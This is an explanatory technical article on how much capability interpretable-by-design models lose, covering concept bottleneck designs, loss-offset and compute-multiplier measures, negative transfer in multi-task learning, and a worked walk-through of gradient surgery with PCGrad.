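# The capability cost of interpretable-by-design models: evidence from concept bottlenecks and multi-task learning

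## What a concept branch is and how its cost is measured

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through long lists of numbers that nobody chose and people mostly cannot read. Most interpretability researchers try to make sense of those numbers by taking a network that has already been trained to perform well and probing it to work out what it learned. A smaller group builds readable parts into the network before training begins. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) survey such designs in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. They count a model as intrinsically interpretable if it computes its output through its readable parts, so that changing one changes the output.

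Many of these designs rely on concepts. A concept is a property that people can name and recognise in an input, paired with a variable inside the model that should represent it. The property might be "wing colour" in a photograph of a bird or "legal language" in a paragraph. A concept branch is any part of a network that engineers train to predict concepts, whether or not the final prediction depends on it.

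Researchers have long suspected that making a model readable in this way reduces its performance. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) traces the suspicion to concept-based systems from 2009 for recognising faces and identifying animals, which ordinary networks soon beat on accuracy. A capability tax is the performance a model loses, or the extra compute its developers need to recover it, because the model must satisfy an added requirement such as interpretability. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), a report from the company Guide Labs, argues that for language models this tax is small and does not grow with scale. Judging that claim requires knowing what kind of concept branch a model has and what "small" means.

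### The concept bottleneck

Most networks in this literature have two parts, a backbone and a head. The backbone does most of the computation, turning the input x into a hidden state h, a vector of numbers that summarises the input. The head, often a single linear layer, turns h into the output y. In a bird classifier the output is one score per species, and in a language model it is one score for each token (a word or fragment of a word) that could fill a given position.

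A concept bottleneck model predicts the output only from its predictions of named concepts. One function, φ, which includes the backbone, maps the input to concept predictions, c = φ(x), and another, ψ, maps those predictions to the output, y = ψ(c). Koh and colleagues converted ordinary networks to this form by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a loss term that trains each unit to predict its concept's label. The training data must therefore include concept labels as well as output labels, but the finished model needs only the input.

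The loss for joint training is

L = L_task + λ · L_concept

where L_task measures the error in the final output, L_concept adds up the errors on the individual concepts, and λ is a positive number that sets how much the concept errors count. With λ close to zero the result is an ordinary network that happens to have a narrow layer. With λ very large, φ fits the concepts and nothing else. That limit matches sequential training, in which engineers first fit φ to the concept labels alone and then fit ψ to φ's predictions. There is also an independent version, in which ψ learns from the true concept labels instead of from φ's predictions. Feeding true labels forward like this is teacher forcing. Its weakness is that the finished ψ has to work from predicted concepts, whose errors were absent from its training data.

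This arrangement lets people intervene on the model's concepts. A radiologist who sees that a model has wrongly scored an x-ray as showing a bone spur can overwrite that one value, and the predicted severity of arthritis changes accordingly. The word "bottleneck" is slightly misleading, though, because the loss trains each variable to predict its concept but doesn't stop it from carrying other information that ψ can use. Researchers call this leakage, and *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) counters it with a third loss term that ties each variable to a value determined by its concept alone.

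### Three designs for one bird classifier

One of Koh and colleagues' tasks was to identify which of 200 species a bird in a photograph belonged to. The concepts were 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. An engineer could attach these attributes to the network in three different ways.

The loosest arrangement is a side branch. The species head takes the hidden state h directly, as in any classifier, and 112 further outputs predict the attributes from h. The errors of these outputs enter the loss, so the attributes affect species predictions only by changing h during training. After training, an engineer could delete all 112 outputs without changing any species prediction. Correcting "black wing" to "red wing" in the finished model also has no effect on the predicted species.

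In a strict bottleneck, the species head receives only the 112 attribute values, so correcting the wing colour affects the species prediction. But barring leakage, the head cannot distinguish two species that share all 112 attributes, even if they look clearly different in the photograph.

The remaining option is a bottleneck with a bypass, a path that carries information to the output outside the named concepts. The head becomes ψ(c, z), where z might be an unlabeled vector. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) shows that a wide range of published models fit this template. It also proposes a test that replaces z with a value that does not depend on the input and counts how often the prediction stays the same. If a model relies on its concepts, its predictions will mostly stay the same. At the other extreme, training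 could encode the species directly in z, and the 112 attributes would have no effect on the prediction.

Guide Labs' language models belong to this family. Their concept module splits the hidden state h into a sum over labelled concepts, a sum over unlabelled concepts, and a residual, which is h minus both sums. The head receives their total. When the model computes all three parts itself, that total is exactly h, so the head loses nothing if the residual is kept whole. Training therefore has to push the model to use the concepts, and Madsen and colleagues do this by randomly dropping the residual and sometimes substituting true concept labels.

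### Concept supervision as a second task

Multi-task learning means training one model on several tasks at once so that they share parameters. In the usual notation, as set out in *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a shared encoder computes h = f(x) and each task k has its own head, ŷ_k = g_k(h). The hope is that features useful for one task will help with another. In an early demonstration, described in *Multitask Learning*, Caruana (1997) trained a small network to predict steering direction from a 32-pixel strip of a simulated road. Adding eight outputs, including the number of lanes and the positions of the road's edges, and training on the same images gave a steering error about 16% lower than that of the best single-task network and about 28% lower than that of the average one. The extra outputs were in effect concepts predicted in a side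 branch, so the capability cost of adding such a branch can be negative.

Concept supervision fits the definition because naming the species is one task and predicting the attributes is another. A side branch fits it exactly. In a jointly trained bottleneck, the two heads sit in series instead of side by side, but the parameters of φ still receive a gradient (the direction of change that raises a loss fastest, which training steps against) from both losses, combined as g_task + λ · g_concept. If the two gradients conflict, the update to φ is a compromise between them. In sequential and independent training, however, the task gradient never reaches φ, so the two losses cannot conflict in φ, and any accuracy those versions lose must have another cause.

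### Where the cost comes from

In multi-task research, the best-known source of capability loss is interference during training, where two tasks compete for the same parameters and one or both end up worse than if trained alone. One cause is limited capacity. Wu and colleagues trained tiny networks on pairs of tasks, varying the number of hidden units. With two units, some pairs ended with one task at 100% training accuracy and the other at about 74%. With seven or more, every task reached 100%. Results from tiny networks are weak evidence about large ones, but if limited capacity causes the interference, a bigger backbone should reduce it.

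A bigger backbone cannot make up for information missing from the concepts. If the 112 attributes leave out the one marking that separates two species of sparrow, a strict bottleneck will confuse them at any size. Debot and Marra call the resulting accuracy gap inevitable because writing down a concept set that covers everything the task needs is often infeasible in practice. They also point out that a simple head can fail even when the concepts are sufficient. For example, a linear ψ cannot compute "exactly one of these two attributes is present" from the two attributes alone.

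Concept predictors and concept vectors also take up parameters and computation that could have gone into the backbone. For a fixed list of concepts, this overhead grows in proportion to d, the length of the hidden state, while the backbone grows roughly with d² times the number of layers, so the overhead's share shrinks as models get larger. By Madsen and colleagues' count, the concept module makes up about 89% of all parameters in a 10-million-parameter model and about 4% in an 8-billion-parameter model. Differences in overhead can therefore largely determine the results of comparisons between very small models.

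The risk of each cost depends on the design. A side branch risks interference and adds some machinery during training, but it cannot lose information because the head still receives all of h. A jointly trained strict bottleneck can incur all three costs. Adding a bypass can recover the missing information, but the predictions then depend partly on unnamed features.

### Four measures of cost

For a classifier, the natural measure is the accuracy gap between the constrained network and a control with the same data, backbone and tuning effort but without the constraint. The choice of control matters a lot. Koh and colleagues trained one control that kept the narrow layer but ignored the concept labels, another that also dropped the narrow layer, and a third that used the labels only in a side branch. The side-branch control is arguably the fairest for measuring the accuracy lost to the bottleneck,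 because it trains on the same labels. A control without them has less to learn from, so the comparison can understate the loss.

Gaps in percentage points also need to be reported with the baseline accuracy. A one-point drop raises the error rate by a fifth if the baseline is 95%, but by a fortieth if it is 60%.

Language models need a finer measure, usually prediction loss. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the token that occurred, averaged over a held-out text. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The loss offset is the difference in this loss between a constrained and an unconstrained model trained with the same compute, meaning the same total number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs). An offset of 0.06 nats means that the constrained model assigns the correct token about 6% less probability, on a geometric average. The comparison is fair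 only if the total includes the operations spent on the concept module, as it does in Madsen and colleagues' accounting.

Loss is a strong candidate for a common measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for comparing models across developers on perplexity, which is the exponential of loss. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards good answers. That stage can make a large difference. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, with roughly equal pretraining losses and capability scores of 127 and 149. A loss offset therefore measures the tax on the pretrained model, and the tax on the finished assistant could be larger or smaller.

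A given offset also represents less time than it used to. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year since. An offset of 0.06 therefore used to equal nearly three years of progress and now equals less than five months.

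The two remaining measures depend on scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the loss of models trained at different sizes. In the simplest version, loss at compute C is

L(C) = L_∞ + r(C), with r(C) = a · C^(−b)

L_∞ is the irreducible part of the loss, which no amount of compute removes because text is partly unpredictable. The reducible part r shrinks as a power of compute, and the exponent b sets how fast. To fit the curve, Madsen and colleagues trained a range of model sizes at each of several fixed compute budgets (a bigger model gets fewer tokens for the same budget) and estimated the lowest achievable loss at each budget. They did this with and without the concept module.

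The compute multiplier is the factor by which compute must increase for the constrained model to reach its twin's loss. Researchers also use compute multipliers to measure progress in general. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) used benchmark scores instead of loss to estimate that public improvements in model design between 2019 and 2025 were equivalent to multiplying compute by 3.7, and improvements in data to multiplying it by 12. Their estimates are for a budget of 10^19 FLOPs, and a multiplier measured at one budget may not hold at another.

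A change in the scaling exponent shows whether the capability cost grows with compute. Suppose two models start with the same reducible loss, which then falls with exponent 0.15 for the first and 0.14 for the second. After a ten-thousandfold increase in compute, the second model needs about 1.9 times as much compute as the first to match its loss. After a hundred-millionfold increase, it needs about 3.7 times as much. But errors at small scale can distort a fitted exponent. If overhead inflates the loss of the smallest constrained models, their fitted curve starts too high and falls too steeply, which can make the constraint appear to improve scaling.

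### Why a "fixed tax" is ambiguous

Defenders of concept modules sometimes describe their cost as fixed. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), for example, refers to a "fixed tax". Whether this is reassuring depends on which quantity stays fixed.

Suppose the offset in nats is what stays fixed. The unconstrained model has reducible loss r, and the constrained one has r + d at every budget. To cancel the offset, the constrained model must bring its own falling part down from r to r − d. If reducible loss falls as compute to the power −0.15, compute has to rise by a factor of

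(r / (r − d))^(1/0.15)

For illustration, if d = 0.06, the factor is about 1.4 when r = 1.2 and about 4.4 when r = 0.3. The offset is the same in both cases, but the compute needed to erase it, as a multiple of the budget, is more than three times as large in the second.

If the ratio stays fixed instead, the constrained model's reducible loss is always 5% above its twin's. The two assumptions give the same offset of 0.06 nats at r = 1.2, but different offsets at other values of r.

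| Reducible loss r of the unconstrained twin | Compute relative to the first row | Multiplier if the offset stays at 0.06 | Offset if the ratio stays at 5% | Multiplier if the ratio stays at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.06 | 1.4 |
| 0.6 | about 100 | 2.0 | 0.03 | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | about 10,000 | 4.4 | 0.015 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | about 16 million | about 450 | 0.005 | 1.4 |

All the numbers in the table are illustrative, and the last row extrapolates a simple formula a long way, but the pattern does not depend on the details. If the constrained model's loss is higher than its twin's by a constant d, its irreducible loss is L_∞ + d, so no finite amount of compute lets it match the twin once the twin's reducible loss drops to d. If its reducible loss is instead a constant multiple of the twin's, it needs a constant multiple of the twin's compute to reach the same loss.

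The sources of capability cost plausibly affect these curves in different ways. Losing information through a strict bottleneck should raise the floor, since more training cannot recover it. Added components that take a constant 4% of training operations would give a multiplier of about 1.04 at any scale, and the multiplier would fall if their share shrank. The effect of interference between the two tasks is harder to predict. It should fade as models grow if it comes from limited capacity, but it may not if the tasks need incompatible features.

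## Negative transfer: when a second task harms the first

Negative transfer occurs when training a network on a second task makes it worse at the first. Because concept supervision adds a second task, whatever makes ordinary tasks help or harm each other should also affect how much capability a network loses when a concept branch is added.

### Transfer gain

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ForkMerge*, studied the lopsided case in which one task matters and the other exists only to help it. They measured the second task's effect by the transfer gain:

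G(λ) = P_both(λ) − P_alone

P_alone is the main-task performance of a model trained only on the main task, and P_both(λ) is the main-task performance of a model trained on both tasks, with weight λ on the second task's loss. Negative transfer occurs when the difference G = P_both(λ) − P_alone is negative. Jiang and colleagues call it strong if G is negative for every positive λ, and weak if a better choice of λ would remove it. They found both kinds in DomainNet, a collection of images in several styles. Training on the other styles as well helped a model recognise paintings at low weights and hurt at high ones, but it hurt recognition of quick sketches at every weight.

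Like an accuracy gap, G is a fair comparison only if the two models match in size, main-task data, compute and tuning. Usually they can't match in all of these. For instance, if the second task has its own examples, the joint model must either see fewer main-task examples or use more compute in training.

Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019) showed in *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?* that whether joint training does harm can depend on whether the comparison holds fixed the size of each network or the total compute. They took five vision tasks, such as estimating depth and detecting edges, and trained a network on each combination of them, using 3.9 million images from scans of about 600 buildings. A small network that learned all five tasks had a total loss 19.00% worse than that of five separate networks of the same size. It did 0.34% better than five networks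 that each had a fifth of its compute.

The equal-budget comparison makes sense for a robot that needs all five outputs from a limited processor, but not for concept supervision, where a developer who leaves out the concepts can still use the whole backbone for the main task. The 19% figure is more relevant, although it averages over five tasks and the capability tax concerns only the main task.

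### Why related tasks can help

In *Learning Many Related Tasks at the Same Time With Backpropagation*, Caruana identified five ways a second task can help. All of them arise because training sums the gradients from every task at the layer the tasks share.

Suppose two tasks both depend on some feature F of the input. If their labels contain independent errors, a network that learns both can average out the errors and learn F more accurately. Even with perfect labels, one task may reveal F only in some examples. Caruana's illustration is a task whose answer is "A or F". When A is true, the answer is true whatever F is, so it carries no information about F. A second task whose answer is "not-A or F" reveals F in those examples. The stronger signal about F then helps the network pick out the few inputs on which F depends.

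One task can also help another through "eavesdropping". A feature may be useful for a task but hard to learn from it, because the task depends on the feature in a complicated way. If a second task depends on the same feature more simply, the network learns the feature from that task and can use it for both. In the simplest case, the second task is to predict the feature itself, as when a bird classifier learns wing colour from wing-colour labels.

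The remaining mechanism affects which solution the network learns. Several sets of hidden features may fit a task equally well, and Caruana found in constructed examples that networks trained on two tasks usually learned a set that suited both. He also found that when training on one task strongly steered the network away from a set of features, the network usually did not use that set for the other task either, even though training on the other task alone did not steer it either way.

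Two of Caruana's applications come close to concept supervision. In the first, a network located doorknobs in images from a robot's camera. Training it to also predict features such as the positions of the door's edges and frame cut its error by 23.5% relative to the best single-task network. The second used records of 14,199 pneumonia patients to rank them by risk from what a hospital knows before admitting them. The records included 35 lab results that hospitals usually obtain only after admission, so Caruana used them as extra outputs during training, much like concept labels, rather than as inputs. The extra outputs reduced error at all five risk cut-offs, though only three of the reductions were statistically significant.

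All of these benefits except the bias towards shared features depend on the main task having too little data to teach the network well. Concept labels should therefore help a bird classifier trained on a few thousand photographs more than a language model trained on trillions of tokens.

### Capacity and a worked example

Limited capacity in the shared layers is a more basic cause of negative transfer than gradient conflict, which researchers often blame. Gradient conflict occurs when a small step that helps one task harms the other. In *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020) analysed the capacity limit in linear networks, where a small example is enough to show the effect.

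Suppose the correct output is θ₁ · x for task 1 and θ₂ · x for task 2, where θ₁ and θ₂ are unit vectors 60 degrees apart. The inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, and the labels contain no noise. The two tasks share one hidden unit, which computes b · x for a single direction b. Each task's head can only multiply that number by a constant.

Once a head has the best constant, a task whose vector lies at angle α to b has a squared error of sin²α. If b lies between the two vectors, at α degrees from θ₁, the total error is

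sin²α + sin²(60° − α) = 1 − ½ · cos(2α − 60°)

This is lowest at α = 30°, where b bisects the angle. Each task then has an error of sin²30° = 0.25, a quarter of its target's variance. Either task alone would have an error of zero. With two hidden units, the network can represent both vectors, so both errors are zero.

Two vectors that point in exactly opposite directions could share one unit without any loss, because one head could multiply the unit's output by a negative number. Sharing is most harmful when the vectors are at right angles.

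If task 1 is the main task and task 2 is a concept, an engineer can choose how much the concept counts. Multiplying the concept's error by λ moves the best b towards one vector or the other:

| Weight λ on the concept | Excess error on the main task | Excess error on the concept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.71 |
| 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.03 |

A low weight λ nearly eliminates the harm to the main task, but the network then predicts the concept badly. So when capacity is short, lowering λ reduces the loss in capability but gives up some of the interpretability that the concept task was meant to provide.

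Wu, Zhang and Ré prove that if k linear tasks share a layer with at least k units, there is an optimum at which every task has exactly the solution it would have reached alone. Spare capacity therefore removes both the harm and the benefit of training the tasks together. They conclude that the shared layer should be narrower than the single-task networks' layers combined, and they test this on six text-classification tasks. The best shared layer had 100 units, against 1,205 for the six separate networks together. It raised average accuracy from 82.6% to 85.1%, but accuracy at classifying questions by type fell from 85.7% to 78.7%.

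Caruana disagrees, reporting that restricting capacity to force tasks to share usually hurts performance. The two positions can be reconciled because the theorem describes the minimum of the training loss, whereas Caruana stopped training each task when its performance on held-out data peaked. A network starts with random features that all its tasks use, and it develops separate features for each task only if training leads it to. Tasks can therefore help each other during training even in a network with enough capacity to keep them separate.

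### Evidence from vision, translation and language models

Standley and colleagues compared networks trained on two vision tasks with pairs of half-size networks trained on one task each. In the small network, learning surface normals (the direction in which each visible surface faces) improved all four of the other tasks, by 1.4% to 12.3%, but predictions of the normals got worse with every partner task. Similar tasks were not especially good partners. Depth and surface normals both concern three-dimensional shape, yet on average the two tasks did slightly worse when learned together than when learned separately.

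Standley and colleagues concluded that tasks are much more likely to benefit from each other in a larger network, but their results only weakly support the capacity argument. The average effect rose from −1.15% in the small network to +13.54% in the large one, though a few very large gains in edge and keypoint detection account for most of the rise. Of the 20 combinations of a task and a partner, 11 showed a gain in the small network and 12 in the large one. The pattern of which partner helped which task was also almost unrelated between the two networks.

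Semantic segmentation, which labels each pixel with the type of object it shows, improved with all four partner tasks in both networks. But when Standley and colleagues trained the large network on only 200,000 images, segmentation did worse with three of the four. This result fits poorly with Caruana's view that extra tasks help most when data are scarce.

Translation experiments give clearer evidence that interference depends on model size. *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation* (Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues, 2022) compared models that translate only from English to Spanish with models that also translate into other languages. When 15 million Spanish examples made up a fifth of the training data, interference was severe in models with 11 million and 44 million parameters. It disappeared at 176 million parameters, and at about 700 million the other languages clearly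 helped.

Shaham and colleagues then varied the other languages. With the full Spanish dataset, it made little difference whether the competing data came from French or Chinese, or whether the same number of examples covered one language or fourteen. Increasing the total amount of competing data made interference worse in small models, but large models could benefit from it. The usual setting for how often to sample from small datasets also caused avoidable interference in the larger models. They suspect that poor tuning explains some earlier reports of severe interference.

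Interference may fade more slowly as models grow if developers increase data in step with model size, as they often do, than if they hold the data fixed. A 176-million-parameter model with 15.2 million Spanish examples had the same ratio of parameters to main-task data as a 44-million-parameter model with 3.8 million. Both switched from benefit to harm at the same proportion of competing data.

More recent work on language models supports a similar conclusion. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments on models with between 10 million and 8 billion parameters. They fitted the loss on a language to the equation

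L = L_∞ + A · K^φ / N^α + B · K^ψ / D^β

where K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens in that language. The exponents φ and ψ show how adding languages changes the need for capacity and for data. The fit gave φ = 0.11, a mild cost in capacity, and ψ = −0.04, meaning that each language needs slightly less data of its own because the others help. To serve four times as many languages without loss on any of them, a developer needs about 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total tokens.

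In this equation, quadrupling the number of languages makes the capacity term about 16% larger at any model size. The penalty in nats therefore shrinks as models grow, but cancelling it always takes the same multiple of parameters. This fixed ratio is the more benign form of a "fixed tax". It is constant partly because of the form of the equation, which Longpre and colleagues chose from several because it was simple to interpret as well as a good fit.

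They also found that one language often helped another without being helped in return. Across all pairs of languages, how much language A helped B was almost unrelated to how much B helped A. English was among the most useful partners for other languages but lost the most efficiency from multilingual training, since it gained less from them than they gained from it. A language model that learns concepts is arguably in a similar position to English, because its main task already has an enormous amount of data and the concepts add little.

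Mueller, Andrews and Dredze (2022), in *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?*, compared two ways of fine-tuning the language model T5 on several tasks. One gave each task its own head, and the other used a fully shared model that wrote every answer as text. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the same tasks tended to gain or lose in both designs. Scores on RTE, which tests whether one sentence implies another, rose from 61.3 to 65.0 with separate heads and from 59.3 to 68.5 in the text-to-text model. Scores on MNLI, a similar test, fell from 80.3 to 78.2 and from 80.6 to 79.0, respectively.

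Joint training with separate heads lowered the average GLUE score by about 0.9 points in a small T5 and by only 0.1 in a larger one. But the loss on MNLI was 2.1 points in the small model and 2.5 in the larger one, so increasing model size can reduce the average loss without reducing the loss on a particular task.

Kang (2025), in *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction*, found severe negative transfer in a much smaller setting. The networks predicted three properties of alloys from their composition: electrical resistivity (52,388 samples), hardness (800) and whether the alloy forms a glass (840). Joint training lowered R², the share of variance that the model explains, from 0.897 to 0.844 for resistivity and from 0.832 to 0.694 for hardness. But it raised the share of glass-forming alloys that the model identified from 61.7% to 72.2%.

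Data imbalance explains much of the damage to hardness prediction. When Kang cut the resistivity data to 5,000 samples, the joint model's R² for hardness rose to 0.866. Its gain over the original single-task network, which reached 0.832, may reflect only a weak baseline rather than positive transfer, because Kang separately trained a backbone and head on the hardness data alone and reached 0.868.

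The damage to resistivity is closer to what a concept branch might do, since resistivity had plenty of data. To offset the imbalance in data, Kang multiplied the hardness loss by 65 and the glass-forming loss by 62 in the main experiments. In later runs with a weight of 10, joint training gave an R² of 0.874 for resistivity, which reversed about half of the drop. The weights on small extra tasks can evidently have a large effect on performance on a larger task.

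### How far the analogy with concept supervision holds

Even where the main loss and the concept loss both train the backbone, translation and alloys are imperfect guides to concept supervision.

Concept labels usually describe inputs that the model would have learned from anyway. The label "legal language" applies to a passage already in the training data, whereas a French sentence takes up training compute that could have gone to Spanish. Sharing inputs also prevents a kind of harm that Wu, Zhang and Ré produced in simulations, using two tasks with nearly identical weight vectors but inputs that varied mostly along different directions. The second task harmed the first until the second had many examples.

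Concepts also often help to predict the output. People choose "beak shape" as a concept for a bird classifier because it helps to distinguish species. In the worked example, this corresponds to a small angle between the two vectors. If they were 10 degrees apart instead of 60, each task would have an excess error of about 0.008. Language models are a harder case, because a long list of general-purpose concepts will include many that do little to help predict the next token.

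The asymmetry between the tasks also helps developers. A translation service has to balance its languages against each other, but the capability tax depends only on the main task, so a developer can lower λ until the harm to that task is acceptable. The concepts must still be accurate enough to use, though, and a model with weak negative transfer in Jiang and colleagues' sense might have no value of λ that gives both good outputs and usable concepts.

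A strict bottleneck also causes error by restricting what reaches the output, regardless of any competition between tasks. Suppose the head in the worked example received only the concept's predicted value. Even if that prediction were perfect, the main task would have an excess error of sin²60° = 0.75, no matter how many hidden units the network had.

### What the analogy predicts

For a fixed list of concepts and a fixed amount of data, the capability cost of interference should fall as the backbone grows. Side branches provide the cleanest test because they lose no information. If a side branch's capability cost in nats did not fall with size at all, limited capacity would be a poor explanation for it. If data grow along with the model, results from translation and multilingual models suggest that the offset shrinks but the compute multiplier may not.

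The harm to the output task should grow with the number of irrelevant concepts, mainly because their weights add up. In the example with a single hidden unit, suppose that 12 concepts all track the photograph's background, which is unrelated to the species. Each has a weight of 0.1, so together they outweigh the species task by 1.2 to 1. The unit then represents only the background, and the species head does no better than predicting the average. With nine such concepts, the unit would have represented the species instead. Real networks have many units, so the change should be less abrupt, but the same pressure exists. Koh and colleagues' loss adds up the errors on all the concepts, so a longer list increases their total weight unless engineers reduce λ. Shaham and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since the total amount of competing data mattered much more than the number of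 languages.

Noisy concept labels should also increase the loss in capability. Wu, Zhang and Ré analyse two tasks with the same true weights, where only the second has noisy labels. If the tasks share one unit, the noise tilts the shared direction away from the true one, and putting more weight on the clean task tilts it back. They also tested reweighting on chest x-rays, replacing 20% of the labels for one of two diseases with random ones. Across ten pairs of diseases, a method that gives less weight to noisy tasks improved average AUC by 1.0 percentage point over equal weights. AUC measures how well the model ranks positive cases above negative ones.

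The kind of label noise also matters. Random errors average out as the number of labels grows, so they should do little lasting damage to the backbone in a large dataset. More labels reinforce systematic errors, however. If an automatic labeller marks every passage containing the word "court" as legal language, including reports on tennis, the network will learn that mistake more thoroughly as the dataset grows.

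## Gradient conflict and what gradient surgery can fix

Limited capacity can harm a task even when training finds the best parameters the network allows. Many multi-task researchers have instead blamed conflicting gradients, which they say prevent training from finding those parameters. If they are right, a developer could reduce the capability lost to a concept branch by editing gradients during training, without a bigger backbone or a better list of concepts.

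### When conflict does damage

At each step, training subtracts η · d from the shared parameters, where d is some combination of the task gradients and η, the learning rate, is a small number. The loss on task i then falls by about

η · (g_i · d)

where g_i is that task's gradient. If d is the plain sum g₁ + g₂, the loss on task 1 falls by about η times |g₁|² + g₁ · g₂. The gradients conflict when g₁ · g₂ is negative, which means that they point more than 90 degrees apart. Each task then makes less progress than it would alone, and a task with a short gradient may get worse.

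Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, point out that conflict is not harmful in itself, since the summed gradient is still the right direction for reducing the summed loss. They argue that it does damage when it coincides with two other conditions, a combination they call the "tragic triad". One is a large difference in the lengths of the gradients, which they measure by

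Φ = 2|g₁||g₂| / (|g₁|² + |g₂|²)

Φ is 1 when the lengths are equal and approaches 0 as they diverge. If one gradient is much longer, it dominates the sum.

The remaining condition is high curvature, meaning that the gradients change quickly along the step. The formula for the fall in loss assumes that they stay constant, so a step may help the dominant task less than predicted and hurt the other task more. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a two-parameter problem in which each task's loss forms a deep, curved valley. The optimiser Adam reached the floor of one valley and stalled before the point where the valleys meet.

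They also looked for the triad in a simulated robot arm learning to reach for a target and press a button. Over the first 100 iterations, curvature stayed positive and grew. Until the arm began to learn its second task, conflicting gradients were usually opposed enough, and different enough in size, to matter. Because this test covered one pair of tasks over a short stretch of training, it shows that the triad can occur in a neural network but not how common it is.

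### PCGrad step by step

Gradient surgery means altering task gradients before combining them. Yu and colleagues' version, PCGrad (for "projecting conflicting gradients"), works as follows:

1. Compute each task's gradient on the shared parameters separately.
2. For each task i, go through the other tasks in random order. If task i's gradient, as edited so far, has a negative dot product with task j's original gradient, replace g_i with g_i − (g_i · g_j / |g_j|²) g_j. Otherwise leave it alone.
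3. Add up the edited gradients and pass the sum to the usual optimiser.

The subtraction in step 2 removes the part of g_i that points against g_j. What remains is perpendicular to g_j, so to a first approximation it neither helps nor harms task j.

Suppose a bird classifier's backbone has only two parameters. At some step, the species loss has the gradient (3, 1) and a concept loss has the gradient (−1, 1). Their dot product is −3 + 1 = −2, so they conflict. The squared lengths are 10 and 2, and the projections are

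task: (3, 1) − (−2/2)(−1, 1) = (2, 2)

concept: (−1, 1) − (−2/10)(3, 1) = (−0.4, 1.2)

The combined gradient is (1.6, 3.2), whereas the plain sum of the original gradients is (2, 2).

The dot product of a combined gradient with a task's original gradient measures how much the update helps that task. The plain sum gives 8 for the species task and 0 for the concept, while PCGrad gives 8 and 1.6. PCGrad therefore improves on the plain sum only for the concept, and the species task still falls short of the 10 it would get from its own gradient. With different gradients, PCGrad could have helped or hurt the species task.

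A result proved in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) explains this. At each step, PCGrad is equivalent to multiplying each task's loss by a factor of at least 1. In the example, (1.6, 3.2) is 1.2 times the task gradient plus 2 times the concept gradient, so PCGrad has in effect raised the concept's weight λ from 1 to about 1.67 and lengthened the step. When two tasks conflict, the one with the shorter gradient always gets the larger factor. If that is the concept, PCGrad raises the concept's weight relative to the main task's, which is the wrong change for a developer who wants to protect the main task.

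PCGrad does not fully remove the dominance of long gradients either. *Tackling Failure Modes of PINNs and PIKANs Using Conflict-Free Gradients* (2026), a paper on networks trained to satisfy physical equations, shows that with two losses, PCGrad's update depends on the square of their relative gradient lengths. In the example, the species task makes five times as much progress as the concept, which matches the ratio of their squared gradient lengths.

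Yu and colleagues give conditions under which one PCGrad step leaves the summed loss of two tasks no higher than a plain step would. The cosine of the angle between the gradients must be at most −Φ, the curvature must be high enough, and the step must be large enough. The example fails the first condition because its cosine is −0.45 and −Φ is −0.75. It would pass if the concept gradient were about half as long. For very small steps, PCGrad still reduces the summed loss faster in the example, at a rate of 9.6 compared with 8 for the plain sum, but only because its combined gradient is longer. Raising the plain sum's learning rate by 26% would make the steps equally long and increase its rate to 10.1. When PCGrad does better in a comparison at a single learning rate, the reason may therefore be a longer step rather than a better direction.

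In the original experiments on CIFAR-100, an image dataset split into 20 classification tasks, a single network trained with PCGrad reached 71% accuracy, compared with 67.7% for independently trained networks. On a simulated robotics benchmark, PCGrad solved all tasks in a set of 10 and about 70% in a set of 50, while ordinary joint training solved fewer than half in either set. Yu and colleagues also found that PCGrad performed much worse when they kept its changes to gradient length but discarded its changes to direction.

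### Protecting only the main task

PCGrad treats all tasks alike, but the capability tax concerns only the main task. A developer can instead project only the concept gradient. In the example, the combined gradient becomes (3, 1) + (−0.4, 1.2) = (2.6, 2.2). The projected concept gradient is perpendicular to the task gradient, so first-order progress on the species task is 10, the same as without the concept.

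A cruder option is to stop the concept gradient before it reaches the backbone. The concept head still learns to predict concepts from the hidden state, but only the task gradient updates the backbone.

| Method | Combined gradient | Progress on species | Progress on concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (2, 2) | 8 | 0 |
| PCGrad | (1.6, 3.2) | 8 | 1.6 |
| Project only the concept gradient | (2.6, 2.2) | 10 | −0.4 |
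| Stop the concept gradient | (3, 1) | 10 | −2 |

Progress here is the dot product with the original gradient, and a negative number means the loss rises. The last column leaves out what the concept head learns by adjusting its own parameters.

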